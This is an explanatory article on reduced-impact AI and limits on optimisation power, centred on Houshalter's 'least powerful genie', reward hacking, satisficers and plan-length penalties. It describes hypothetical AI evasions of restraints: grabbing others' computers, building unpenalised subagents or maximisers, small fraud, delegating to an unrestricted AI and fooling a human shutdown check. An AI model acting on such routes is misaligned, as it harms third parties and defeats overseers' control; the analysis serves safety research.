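# Reduced-impact AI and limits on how hard an optimiser can exploit loopholes

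## Loophole-seeking AI and the idea of making it no stronger than its task needs

Reduced-impact AI is an approach to AI safety for systems whose goals may turn out to be wrong. Designers limit what the system can do in pursuit of its goal rather than trying to perfect the goal. They usually penalise the system for changing the world, and related proposals penalise computation, long plans or unusual behaviour. Much of the early work dates from around 2015 and concerns AI systems far more capable than people.

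### Loopholes and the power behind them

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible plans for one that scores well on a stated goal. Suppose someone wants an optimiser to remove spam from an email account and keep everything else, but the stated goal is only to have as few spam messages as possible in the inbox. This is a proxy objective, a written or measured goal that only approximates what its designers want. An optimiser that deletes all incoming mail gets a perfect score. It has found a loophole, a way to score well on the proxy objective without doing what the designers wanted.

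If a weak program exploits this loophole, its owner loses some mail. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a very powerful AI that is given the same request and could filter spam by shutting down the internet. The loophole is the same, since no mail means no spam, but the more powerful AI can do more harm by exploiting it. The paper also considers a request to cure someone's cancer. A weak system looks for compounds that attack cancer cells, while a powerful one could satisfy the wording by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

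More search makes loophole-seeking worse even when the AI's resources stay the same. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high-scoring plans over the plans it would pick by default, and a proxy objective that works well under light pressure can fail under heavy pressure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for using bleach, because good cleaning normally goes with heavy use of bleach. The robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Amodei and colleagues expected such failures to become more common as systems grew more complex, just as longer programs have more bugs, because every additional strategy is another chance to game the reward.

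In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong considers the extreme case of a search through all possible future worlds for one that passes human inspection. Such a search finds worlds he calls siren worlds, which are terrible to live in but irresistible to whoever inspects them. It also finds many good worlds, and he grants that these may seem likely to be more numerous, since a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to hide it. But an exhaustive search still reaches the siren worlds, which a search that stops early may never find.

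In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a careful designer could write a proxy objective with no loopholes for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. They define a policy as a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and call a proxy hackable if it and the true goal rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. The proxy is not hackable if the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom. But if the owner asks only for the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning it alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

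The general result is much more restrictive. When the robot may choose among all policies, including random ones, only two sorts of proxy are safe from hacking: those that rank every policy exactly as the true goal does, and those that rank all policies equal and so are useless. The simplest version of the proof uses a weighted coin. Suppose the proxy and the true goal never disagree, and take one policy that is best by both and another that is worst by both. The robot can reach any expected score between theirs by tossing the coin to choose between them. Now suppose some other policy does as well on the proxy as a coin with a 30% chance of choosing the best policy, and as well on the true goal as a coin with a 50% chance. A 40% coin then beats that policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true goal, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy,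 so the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true goal does. This proof covers robots that can toss the coin once and stick to the outcome. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with a longer proof, for robots that respond only to their present situation.

They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking, because a learning system may never come across the policies on which the proxy and the goal diverge. Still, they conclude that, in practice, designers who optimise a reward have to prevent hacking by limiting the policies open to the system or the optimisation itself.

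### Friendly AI and the alternative of restraint

The older aim was to build a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are good for people however powerful it becomes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, uses "aligned" in a similar sense, for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe why the ambition is so demanding. The designer starts with a goal and adds that the AI must not kill anyone, then that it must not imprison people, and then that it must not make them unhappy or take away their free will. The list has to grow with the AI's power, because a more powerful AI can affect more of the things people care about. They present Friendly AI as the attempt to specify all of this in as much detail as possible. Other researchers hope that an AI could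 learn it from people.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, want an AI that achieves something while otherwise doing as little in the world as possible. This idea is appealing mainly because it doesn't require a theory of happiness or freedom. If it could be made precise, an AI with the crude goal of making paperclips would make a few more paperclips and leave everything else alone.

The AI alignment wiki Arbital uses a related distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A "Sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, while a "genie" carries out limited orders from people. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its designers could in principle limit its power to what its tasks require. They would also have less to specify, since a safe cure for cancer is probably easier to describe than everything people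 value. The page describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also cites a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to shape the idea of friendly AI. He advises people to work out the problems of a Sovereign first, because those who start with limited systems tend to dismiss problems too soon.

Somebody also has to write down the restraint on an AI, and a badly written restraint can have loopholes of its own. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider the instruction to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". Most people understand it at once, but they report that naive attempts to formalise it usually produce objectives that reward unintended behaviour.

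### The least powerful genie

Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spent much of 2015 publishing short proposals for controlling AI on the discussion forum LessWrong. Many came out of a two-day solitary retreat, and he indexed them that March in *New(ish) AI control ideas*. MIRI counted sixteen ideas from the retreat and noted that he had developed some ideas for reduced impact before it. Those designs centre on penalising an AI for making the world differ from how it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. It is hard to get useful work out of an AI under such a penalty. In *high impact from low impact*, a post from that April, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that destroys an asteroid. Each assumes that the other's signal will be scrambled and the laser will miss.

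A LessWrong contributor who posts as Houshalter thought this way of limiting an AI "quite elaborate and complicated" and offered something simpler. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (Houshalter, 2015) proposed giving the AI itself a reason to use as little intelligence as the task allows. Genies were already a familiar image on the forum. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had sorted them into those one can safely ask to do whatever one should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". Friendly AI would be a genie that could be trusted with any wish, while Houshalter wanted a weak one with only as much intelligence as each wish required.

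The proposal has four parts:

1. The task has a pass-or-fail test, such as a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips, and never takes the form "as many paperclips as possible".
2. A success threshold, 90% in the example, fixes the probability of success at which a plan counts as good enough and the search stops.
3. A computation charge penalises the computing time or memory that the AI spends on finding such a plan.
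4. A further penalty, which Houshalter suggests as an addition, falls on plan length, the number of bits or words needed to write the plan down.

Without the threshold and the charge, Houshalter expects an AI with the same task to use all the computing power it has, rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, and produce a plan that is 99.99% certain to work and involves nanotechnology and taking over the world. When both are in place, the AI gains from improving itself only if doing so saves more time than it takes.

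Readers asked why a plan that takes less computing to find should be any safer. Houshalter answered that a less powerful intelligence could have come up with it, and that nobody worries about humans taking over the world, since they are not intelligent enough to do it. This is a reason to think a world-conquering plan is less likely, but not to expect that the quickest acceptable plan is the one the designers had in mind. The AI might still produce unsafe plans faster than safe ones, as one reader had suggested.

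Houshalter acknowledged that the scheme does not solve friendly AI and may not even be a usable way to reduce impact. The AI "will still try to find any loopholes it can in your task," Houshalter wrote, but the scheme limits how powerful that attempt can be. In the spam filter example, a working penalty would count heavily against shutting down the internet, which takes far more planning than the task needs. The AI could still delete all the mail, and that may well be the plan with the lowest penalty. Houshalter also worried that the AI might submit as its plan a slightly altered copy of its own source code, without the penalty. Armstrong raised the general form of that problem the same month, in *The subagent problem is really hard*.

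### Why charge for computing power when one could supply less of it?

A more obvious way to get a weak genie, and the first Houshalter considers, is to give it slower processors, less memory or a smaller neural network. But the builder has to choose the limit in advance, without knowing how much computing power the task needs or where "above human level" ends and dangerous superintelligence begins. The genie could therefore turn out too weak to solve the task or strong enough to be dangerous. The choice looks even harder given one reader's comment that there is no single human level, because a machine of moderate power will be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

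The builder could find the limit by trial, running copies of the AI with more computing power each time until one solves the problem. Houshalter calls this the simplest way but prefers a "more elegant" one, without arguing that the simplest would fail. One practical drawback is that the builder has to start over for every new task. Another is that if the builder doubles the computing power at each attempt, the copy that succeeds may have almost twice what the task required. With a computation charge, the AI adjusts how much computation it uses to the difficulty of the task, so the builder doesn't have to guess the amount.

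In exchange, the builder gives up a hard limit on the AI's computing power. A throttled machine is weak whatever its goal, but an AI with a computation penalty can use all its hardware, and only a term in its objective discourages it from doing so. If that term is wrong, nothing else holds the AI back. Armstrong's *New(ish) AI control ideas* lists the stock objection that adding restrictions encourages an AI to hack them instead of obeying them, and this applies to a computation penalty. The two methods can be combined, though, and a cautious builder would probably want both a generous hard limit and a penalty for computation within it. Houshalter also relies on a physical barrier, suggesting that designers might keep the AI from reading its own source code.

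### The order of the work

To build this kind of restraint, a designer first gives the task an end point and penalises the computation used to reach it, then penalises longer plans. A short plan that took little computation to find may still be strange or destructive, so the designer can also keep the AI's choices close to what an ordinary agent would do, and penalise changes to the world, but not so heavily that the AI can't do useful work.

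The builder then has to look for ways the design could fail. The loophole may be the easiest plan, the AI's plan may create a second agent that the penalty does not cover, and penalties that look sound in theory may fail during training. After that, the builder still has to choose tasks that suit a restrained AI, find other ways to provide what restraint cannot, and judge how strong the arguments and experimental evidence are.

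## Setting a task that can be finished and charging for the computation spent on it

An AI that tries to collect as many paperclips as possible never finishes, because one more clip always raises its score. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* instead sets a pass-or-fail task. A plan scores 1 if at least 10,080 clips arrive and 0 if fewer do, so clips beyond that number add nothing to the score.

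### Why a bounded goal is not enough

An AI with a bounded goal may still seek unlimited resources. It can't be certain that any plan will work, so its best choice is the plan most likely to succeed, and it can nearly always raise that probability a little. For an AI making a set number of paperclips, Houshalter mentions elaborate sensors to guard against a miscount, and as many spare paperclips as possible in case something happens to the others. Bostrom argued that this might never end, because the AI may always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. One more check then has a higher expected value than stopping. Unlike people, who stop counting because they have other things to do, an AI with a single goal has no other use for its time.

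A deadline solves part of the problem. If the clips have to arrive by noon on Friday, nothing the AI does on Saturday can change the result. But it can still spend the days before Friday gathering resources to make success more certain. Asking for the clips "as soon as possible" is weaker than setting a fixed deadline, because the AI could deliver them promptly and then devote itself to confirming that it had. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists among its topics for further research how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the universe to be used to slightly improve the odds of getting them.

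### Stopping at 90 per cent

Houshalter's success threshold removes the AI's incentive to keep raising its chance of success. Once a plan is 90% likely to succeed, the AI gains nothing by adding guards and recounts to raise that to 99.99%.

The bound on the number of clips is still necessary. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) discusses satisficers, which are agents that accept any option that is good enough. In his example, an option is good enough if it produces at least nine paperclips on average. A reader pointed out that this agent would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, since the average is ten. Under Houshalter's pass-or-fail test, the AI rejects this gamble because it has practically no chance of success.

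The builder should also apply the threshold only once, when the AI submits its plan. If the AI had to keep its estimate above 90% for ever, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information would arrive to lower the estimate, as one comment on Armstrong's post observed.

The threshold doesn't determine which plan the AI picks when several are good enough. Another reader of Armstrong's post objected that a satisficer isn't well defined until that choice is specified, and suggested that a sufficiently good rule for choosing might make a satisficer safe. Houshalter's rule is to pick the plan that needs the least computation to find.

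### The computation charge as a formula

Let s be a way of searching, C(s) the computation it uses and p(s) the plan it ends with. The AI's objective is then:

**Choose s to minimise E[C(s)], subject to P(success | p(s)) ≥ 0.9.**

The E stands for expected value, because the AI can't know in advance exactly how much computation a search will take. One reader asked how the AI could know how long a plan takes to design before designing it. Houshalter replied that it has to predict this, much as an engineer knows a certain kind of machine is possible long before working out the specification. The charge rewards the AI for trying simple ideas before complex ones and for sketching several possible solutions before examining any closely.

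With the condition after the comma, Houshalter makes the penalty conditional on solving the problem. Without it, the AI would do best by computing nothing and producing no plan. Marvin Minsky's "ultimate machine", a box whose only action is to switch itself off, would be close to ideal. But if no plan can reach 90%, the conditional penalty gives the AI no reason ever to give up. A builder could fix this by capping total computation and allowing the AI to report failure.

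The idea of charging an agent for computation is much older than the genie proposal. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in 1991 as rational metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations are worth doing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the value of a computation as the expected increase in the agent's utility from performing it, minus a penalty, usually for the time or energy it uses. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value it stops thinking and acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats each computation as a move, and the agent receives a reward from the world only when it stops computing and decides. In one problem, the agent chooses which cities to evacuate before a tornado by weighing the cost of the evacuations against the expected loss from leaving people in a city that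 suffers major damage.

Rational metareasoning, a theory of efficient thinking, restrains an agent less than the genie's objective does. If enough is at stake, an efficient agent will keep thinking for a very long time, because even a tiny improvement in its decision is worth the computation. Houshalter's threshold removes that incentive because improvement beyond 90% has no value.

Deciding which computations to perform, known as metareasoning, itself takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that in many settings perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none at all, because an agent that skips it reaches the same solution with less computation. Some metareasoning can do better than either extreme. A real AI would therefore only roughly minimise its computation, and the charge would have to include the computation it uses to decide how to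 search. Otherwise, it could do its most intensive computation at that stage without being charged.

### Four ways to get the paperclips

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI has to get 10,080 paperclips and could find any of four plans. The search times are all for the same computer, so they also measure computation. Impact is on an arbitrary scale where an ordinary order of paperclips counts as 1.

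| Plan | Chance of success | Search time | Plan length | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: order 101 boxes of 100 clips | 0.93 | 2 seconds | 60 words | 1 |
| B: order three times over, with guards and counting machines | 0.9999 | 1 hour | 4,000 words | 30 |
| C: charge the boxes to a stranger's account | 0.91 | 1 second | 40 words | 4 |
| D: tell an unrestricted AI to get the clips | 0.97 | 5 seconds | 25 words | 1,000 |

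An AI that maximises its chance of success picks B, even though the goal is bounded. With only the 90% threshold, all four plans are acceptable, so the AI might choose any of them. When a penalty for computation is added, the AI picks C, which saves a second by leaving out the question of how to pay.

The designer wanted A, but the charge for computation still helps because it rules out B, which takes 3,600 times as much computation as C. Anything more elaborate than B, such as a plan to take control of paperclip factories, would presumably take even more. The AI commits a small fraud when it might otherwise have hired guards. This is roughly what Houshalter promised, a genie that still looks for loopholes but puts little power into exploiting them.

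Raising the threshold doesn't reliably make the choice better. At 0.92, C is no longer good enough and the AI picks A. At 0.95, A fails too, and the remaining plan that needs the least computation is D, which is by far the most dangerous. At 0.98, only B is left. Someone who didn't know the four plans couldn't tell that 0.92 was the right setting. Houshalter offers 90% only as an example.

Ordinary metareasoning, which penalises computation but sets no threshold, is just as sensitive, because only a narrow range of penalties produces the plan the designer wanted. Suppose success is worth 1 and each second of search subtracts a fixed penalty. If the penalty is above 0.91, the AI does better to give up. It picks C between about 0.02 and 0.91, A between about 0.013 and 0.02, and D between about 0.000008 and 0.013. Below that, it picks B, because the extra certainty justifies an hour's search.

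### Operations and elapsed time

Houshalter suggests charging for time, memory, hard drive space or any other computing resource, and reasons that less time means fewer processor cycles. That is true only if the hardware stays the same. Suppose the easiest acceptable plan takes 1,000 hours to find on the AI's own computer, and the AI could break into 999 similar machines with an hour's work. If the work divides evenly, it finds the plan in about two hours. A charge on elapsed time therefore rewards the AI for seizing other people's computers, most of all on hard tasks.

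The builder can avoid this by penalising the AI for the total number of operations on every machine that takes part. The search takes the same number of operations whether one computer does it or a thousand, and the break-in adds more, so breaking in increases the penalty. But somebody would have to count operations on computers that the AI doesn't own, and if the builder counts only those on the AI's own machine, the AI can use other people's machines without penalty.

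The boundary is hard to draw even for ordinary software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to agents that operate computer programs through their graphical interfaces. It counts reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results as activities that add delay and should be done only when they are worthwhile. But some of them take place outside the agent. It may have to act to observe something, and a tool may both return information and carry out actions. If an agent sends a question to an outside service, the builder has to decide whether to charge the agent for the few operations needed to send the question or for everything the service does to answer.

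A charge on operations alone leaves out memory use and the computation already done in training. An AI can reduce its operations by looking up answers in a huge table, which uses more memory. A trained system has also done a great deal of computation before anyone gives it a task, and the charge doesn't cover that. If the system learned about fraud during training, it may need hardly any further computation to produce a fraudulent plan.

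Charging for operations also doesn't discourage every kind of self-improvement. Suppose a search would take a billion operations, but the AI can use a million operations to rewrite its code so that the search takes only 500 million. The rewrite reduces the total to 501 million, so it is worthwhile under either charge. The charge can therefore favour a more capable AI on a hard task, though on an easy one the rewrite would use more operations than it saved.

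### Time the plan takes in the world

So far the charge has covered only the search. A plan that the AI found in one second might take ten years to carry out, and nothing in Houshalter's formula counts against it. A builder can charge for that as well by letting the AI choose a finishing time T, measured from the start of the work, and maximise:

**U(T) − λT**

Here U(T) is the value of the world at time T according to a bounded goal, and λ is the penalty per unit of time. Because U is bounded, the AI can never gain by working longer than the difference between U's highest and lowest values, divided by λ. If U runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per day, the job ends within 100 days. The AI chooses T because the builder doesn't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile. This is also why a penalty on computation is preferable to a fixed limit.

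The AI can't escape a time penalty of this kind by giving the work to another system, since time passes whoever does the work. In the paperclip example, the penalty would do little to separate A from C, because the boxes would probably arrive in the same delivery. Like a penalty on the duration of the search, it measures elapsed time, so it rewards the AI for grabbing hardware or taking drastic shortcuts. It also leaves the AI free to look for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so the search can be as intense as before while it lasts. A penalty on total operations and a penalty on time in the world address different weaknesses, and a builder could use both.

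The AI's behaviour after T is a separate problem. If the AI isn't sure whether T has passed, its actions can affect its score only if T hasn't. It may therefore keep acting as if T hasn't passed, even as that becomes less and less likely, with increasingly strange results. The builder could add a reward for the AI being switched off at T, but any successors and helpers would have to be off too. Under one definition, they are all off if a person who saw the world at T would agree that they were. This brings human judgement back into the objective and gives the AI a reason to fool the person. The time penalty may help a little, because deception takes time and an honest shutdown could be quicker.

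### Is an easy plan a safe plan?

Houshalter defended penalising computation by arguing that a weaker mind could also have found the plan. One reader raised a further objection, that the AI can skip simple plans and go straight to complicated ones if it calculates that the simple ones are unlikely to reach 90%. Houshalter called this a feature, since the AI is supposed to use as much computing power as the task takes.

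The argument is strongest for plans whose danger comes from their ingenuity. A search with little computation is unlikely to come up with new nanotechnology, but it can easily find a plan that uses someone else's account. Plan D also takes little computation to find if an unrestricted AI is already available, because the power comes from outside the search. Penalising computation therefore gives some protection when causing great harm is intellectually difficult, but very little when a powerful tool is within easy reach.

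This safeguard also weakens as the task gets harder. Making 10,080 paperclips takes only a few seconds of search, so the AI can remain very limited. Curing a disease might take more thought than any human could supply, and the penalty on computation would then have to be low enough to allow all of it. Houshalter claimed only that the approach "significantly decreases risk".

*Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), one of Armstrong's attempts to design a safer satisficer, includes a test that exposes the same weakness. Armstrong suggests giving the AI hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use and checking whether it would kill all humans. An AI restrained only by a computation charge has no particular reason to pass, because the charge discourages destructive plans through the computation needed to find them, and the test removes that need. Armstrong also suggests having the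 AI establish a measure of optimisation power that doesn't refer to any other goal, and then keep itself low on that measure. This is closer to what Houshalter wanted. As one reader of the genie post complained, limits on time and resources make an AI efficient, and the result only happens to resemble the least powerful genie.

### Who estimates the chance of success?

Applying the threshold requires an estimate of each plan's probability of success. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* proposes getting this estimate from a second AI with unlimited resources, which receives a plan and predicts whether it will succeed. Houshalter calls the second AI safe because it isn't an agent, has no goals and only makes predictions.

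A commenter replied that the program's goal is to predict as accurately as possible, and that the best way to do so is clearly to take over the world and use all available computing power for the calculation. Others thought this confused a program with a person. They argued that a calculator doesn't want anything and Google's search engine does nothing until someone enters a query, so engineers already know how to build programs that aren't agents. The sceptics pointed out that engineers also know how to build safe programs, such as Android, but that this doesn't make a superintelligent program safe. Calling a program "not an agent" describes how it should behave without explaining how to build it.

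Houshalter's example of a pure predictor was Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that tests every possible hypothesis against the data and updates the probability of each. It needs infinite computing power. A critic thought that any practical approximation would benefit from more computing power, which Houshalter took to mean that the approximation would try to get more. Houshalter answered that engineers can build approximations by limiting how long the hypotheses run or by using simpler models, and that neither turns a predictor into an agent.

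The two sides disagree about how the predictor becomes accurate. If it runs a fixed calculation, more computers would make it more accurate, but the calculation includes no search for ways to get them. If it chooses its own methods according to how accurate the result will be, it might choose to acquire more computers. Most existing predictors run fixed calculations, but an unlimited predictor that can judge any plan may not. Houshalter conceded that a good approximation might require "agenty-AI", but thought people could control such an AI because its task is well specified and its only output is a single number.

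Later in the discussion Houshalter called the predictor redundant, since the main AI could use its own estimates to decide when to submit a plan. This removes one dangerous component, but the AI now judges its own plans while being charged for computation. If the charge covers the time spent on estimating, a hasty, optimistic estimate incurs a smaller charge than a careful one. If it doesn't, the AI can do unlimited computation as part of estimating. An outside predictor with a fixed and generous budget seems the better choice, provided it can't act and the main AI can't tamper with it. Even a perfect predictor would approve plan C, because the stranger's paperclips count towards the 10,080.

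### Do satisficers become maximisers?

Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is that a satisficer may not remain one. Let U be what the agent values, such as a number of paperclips. He starts from an inequality:

**E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)**

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes another one, so expected U is at least as high under a maximiser, except in cases where other agents punish maximisers. A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for meeting its target could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry the strategy out. This may be easier for an AI that can rewrite its own code, and its goal gives it no reason not to. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous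 as maximisers unless the designers have very carefully ruled out such tricks.

A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example of a satisficer that has to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, he offers her ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5 on average. A maximiser would wait for the ten and average nine, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming one before the toss.

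Critics answered that the argument works only if the agent's values don't include the target. If Sally gets no more satisfaction from ten paperclips than from nine, she gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded goal, and he and his main critic agreed that they were arguing about definitions. His reply is somewhat persuasive, because the AI that picks plan B is the one that maximises the probability of reaching a bounded goal.

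Sally's problem also depends on her deciding one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she would choose to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Houshalter's AI avoids this problem because it submits a single complete plan and then stops. It is also charged for any computation it uses to rewrite itself and run the result. That improves on a bare satisficer, but only as long as the charge still applies to the rewritten AI. If the new version can drop the charge, becoming a maximiser may be the way to reach 90% with the lowest charge. Another commenter noted that a satisficer that can't change its own code could still build a separate maximiser. Plan D similarly gives the job to a maximiser that already exists.

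### Agents that aim for a set amount

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has tried to design agents that don't maximise anything about the state of the world. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* (2024) describes their basic form. The agent has an aspiration, for example that the expected number of apples it brings home should equal a given value. This requirement prevents it from behaving as a maximiser, which an ordinary satisficer can still do because it only has to get *at least* that value.

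The agent first works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, the method guarantees that it can meet any aspiration between the two. In the simplest proof, the agent chooses at random between the policy with the highest expected total and the policy with the lowest, with the odds set so that the average equals the aspiration. The project's members reject this as a way to behave, because an agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so, on average, by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

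At each step of their algorithm, the agent picks one action that would bring in no more than it still needs and another that would bring in no less. It chooses between them at random, with odds that keep the expected total on target, and then adjusts its target for the next step according to what happened. The agent is free to choose which two actions to consider. Usually only one policy, or a handful of equivalent ones, maximises a goal, but a great many satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to select a safe one.

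The project's first such criteria didn't work. In a test problem, the agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion was to keep its aspirations away from the extremes of what was possible, and the agent harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. Another was to avoid extreme harvests, so the agent did nothing for four days and then had to harvest six apples on each of the last two. When the project combined the criteria, the agent still harvested six on the first day. Heitzig's group attributes these failures to evaluating only one step ahead, and is developing criteria that take later actions into account.

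Houshalter's threshold is a special case of an aspiration. The project also lets the agent aim for a range of values, and a range from 90% to 100% for the probability of reaching an acceptable state is the same requirement as the genie's. In the paperclip task, a narrower range, from 90% to 95%, would stop the agent from choosing B or D with certainty, but would still allow it to carry out B some of the time. This is because the guarantee concerns averages, as in the example of the ice age and the greenhouse. The agent could carry out B with a probability of 93% and otherwise do nothing, and its success rate of just under 93% would be within the range.

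Houshalter chooses among acceptable plans by speed alone, which is why C beats A by a second in the example. The SatisfIA group would choose by safety criteria instead, but recommends against strictly optimising even those. It would keep some randomness in the choice, because any list of safety criteria may be incomplete.

Besides penalising computation, the design requires a decision rule that is written by hand and kept separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out an AI that consists of a single large neural network. In spring 2024 about a dozen people were working on the design for a few hours a week, in simple simulated environments. An agent that never maximises might still cause another agent to do so, but the project had left a rule against this out of scope for the time being.

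## Charging for the length of the plan

The penalty on computation applies only to the search for a plan, and a quick search can still find an elaborate one. Houshalter's further penalty applies to the length of the plan itself. Elaborate plans usually take more text to describe. Instructions for building nanotechnology, for example, would be far longer than the few lines needed to order boxes of paperclips. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* gives nanotechnology hidden in the plan as an example of what a preference for simple plans might prevent.

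If L(p) is the length of a plan in words and μ is the penalty per word, the AI's objective becomes:

**Choose s to minimise E[C(s) + μL(p(s))], subject to P(success | p(s)) ≥ 0.9.**

In the four-plan example, this penalty makes the outcome worse. Plan C, the small fraud, beats the honest order at any value of μ because it is shorter and quicker to find. Once a word counts for more than about 0.27 seconds of search, the AI switches to plan D, a 25-word plan to hand the job to an unrestricted AI.

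### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a fixed language. Most things have many descriptions of different lengths. A string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to write out in full, but a program that prints "01" 500,000 times needs only a few hundred. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

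A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than a string of n bits, and there are 2^n such strings. So fewer than one string in 1,000 can have a program that much shorter than itself.

A builder can't charge for Kolmogorov complexity exactly, because no program can compute it for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Finding a program that produces the plan shows only that the plan's complexity is no greater than that program's length. In practice, the builder has to charge for the length of the plan the AI actually writes.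 This rewards the AI for compressing its plans, which takes computation, so reducing the charge for length can increase the charge for computation.

A plan's length is also a poor guide to the size of its effects. Changing "order 101 boxes" to "order 101 million boxes" adds one word. Instructions for a machine that copies itself forever may be barely longer than instructions for one that stops after the first copy. A length penalty discourages detail, so it discourages large schemes only when they need a lot of detail.

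### The language of the plan

Programmers can write the same thing in many languages, and its complexity depends on which one they use. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

**|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c**

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in language U that outputs x. The proof uses an interpreter, a program in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of a V program gives a U program that is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

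The choice of language matters a great deal for short plans. Kolmogorov expected the estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Even a gap of hundreds of bits is far bigger than a limit of 20 bits. But according to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence, there is some machine on which its complexity is as low as possible.

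*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build such a machine. An existing language is changed in one place, so that a certain very short program makes the computer run a certain long one. This could shorten a 4,000-word plan to a single symbol without changing its effect on the world. Nobody restraining an AI would do this on purpose, but ordinary languages are full of such abbreviations, so an instruction to start a nuclear war can be shorter than directions to the post office.

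A predictor with enough data can overcome a bad choice of language, but an agent may not. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct the bias from its language, so the bias can last indefinitely. The paper constructs two cases in which this makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Those results are about the length of hypotheses about the world, while Houshalter's penalty applies to the length of plans. Still, a genie that submits one plan and stops would get no feedback about whether its language had made a terrible plan look simple.

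### Choosing the best of a million

A strict length limit caps the number of plans an AI can choose from, whatever language the plans are written in. There are only 2^n strings of n bits, so an AI that must submit exactly 20 bits has at most 1,048,576 plans to choose from and, however intelligent it is, can do no better than the best of them. If it may also submit shorter strings, the maximum roughly doubles, unless the language lets no plan be the beginning of another, in which case the limit is still 2^n. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also measure optimisation power in bits, as the number of times an optimiser can halve the space of possibilities.

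Suppose one plan in a billion would be a disaster and score better than any harmless plan. If the million available plans are a random sample, the chance that they include such a plan is about 1 in 1,000. With a limit of 40 bits, the AI has about 1.1 trillion plans to choose from, which would include about 1,100 such plans on average. Armstrong's siren worlds are dangerous for the same reason.

This calculation has two weaknesses. The first is that 20 bits holds very little text. In a language of 4,096 words, each word takes 12 bits, so a 20-bit plan fits only one word and part of another. Plan D's 25 words would take 300 bits, which allows 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, different plans. A word limit loose enough for useful English sentences therefore hardly restricts the number of plans.

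The other is the assumption that short plans are a random sample. People give short names to things they often talk about, including banks, armies and computers, so short sentences in a natural language refer to powerful things unusually often.

### Are short plans equivalent to quantilisers?

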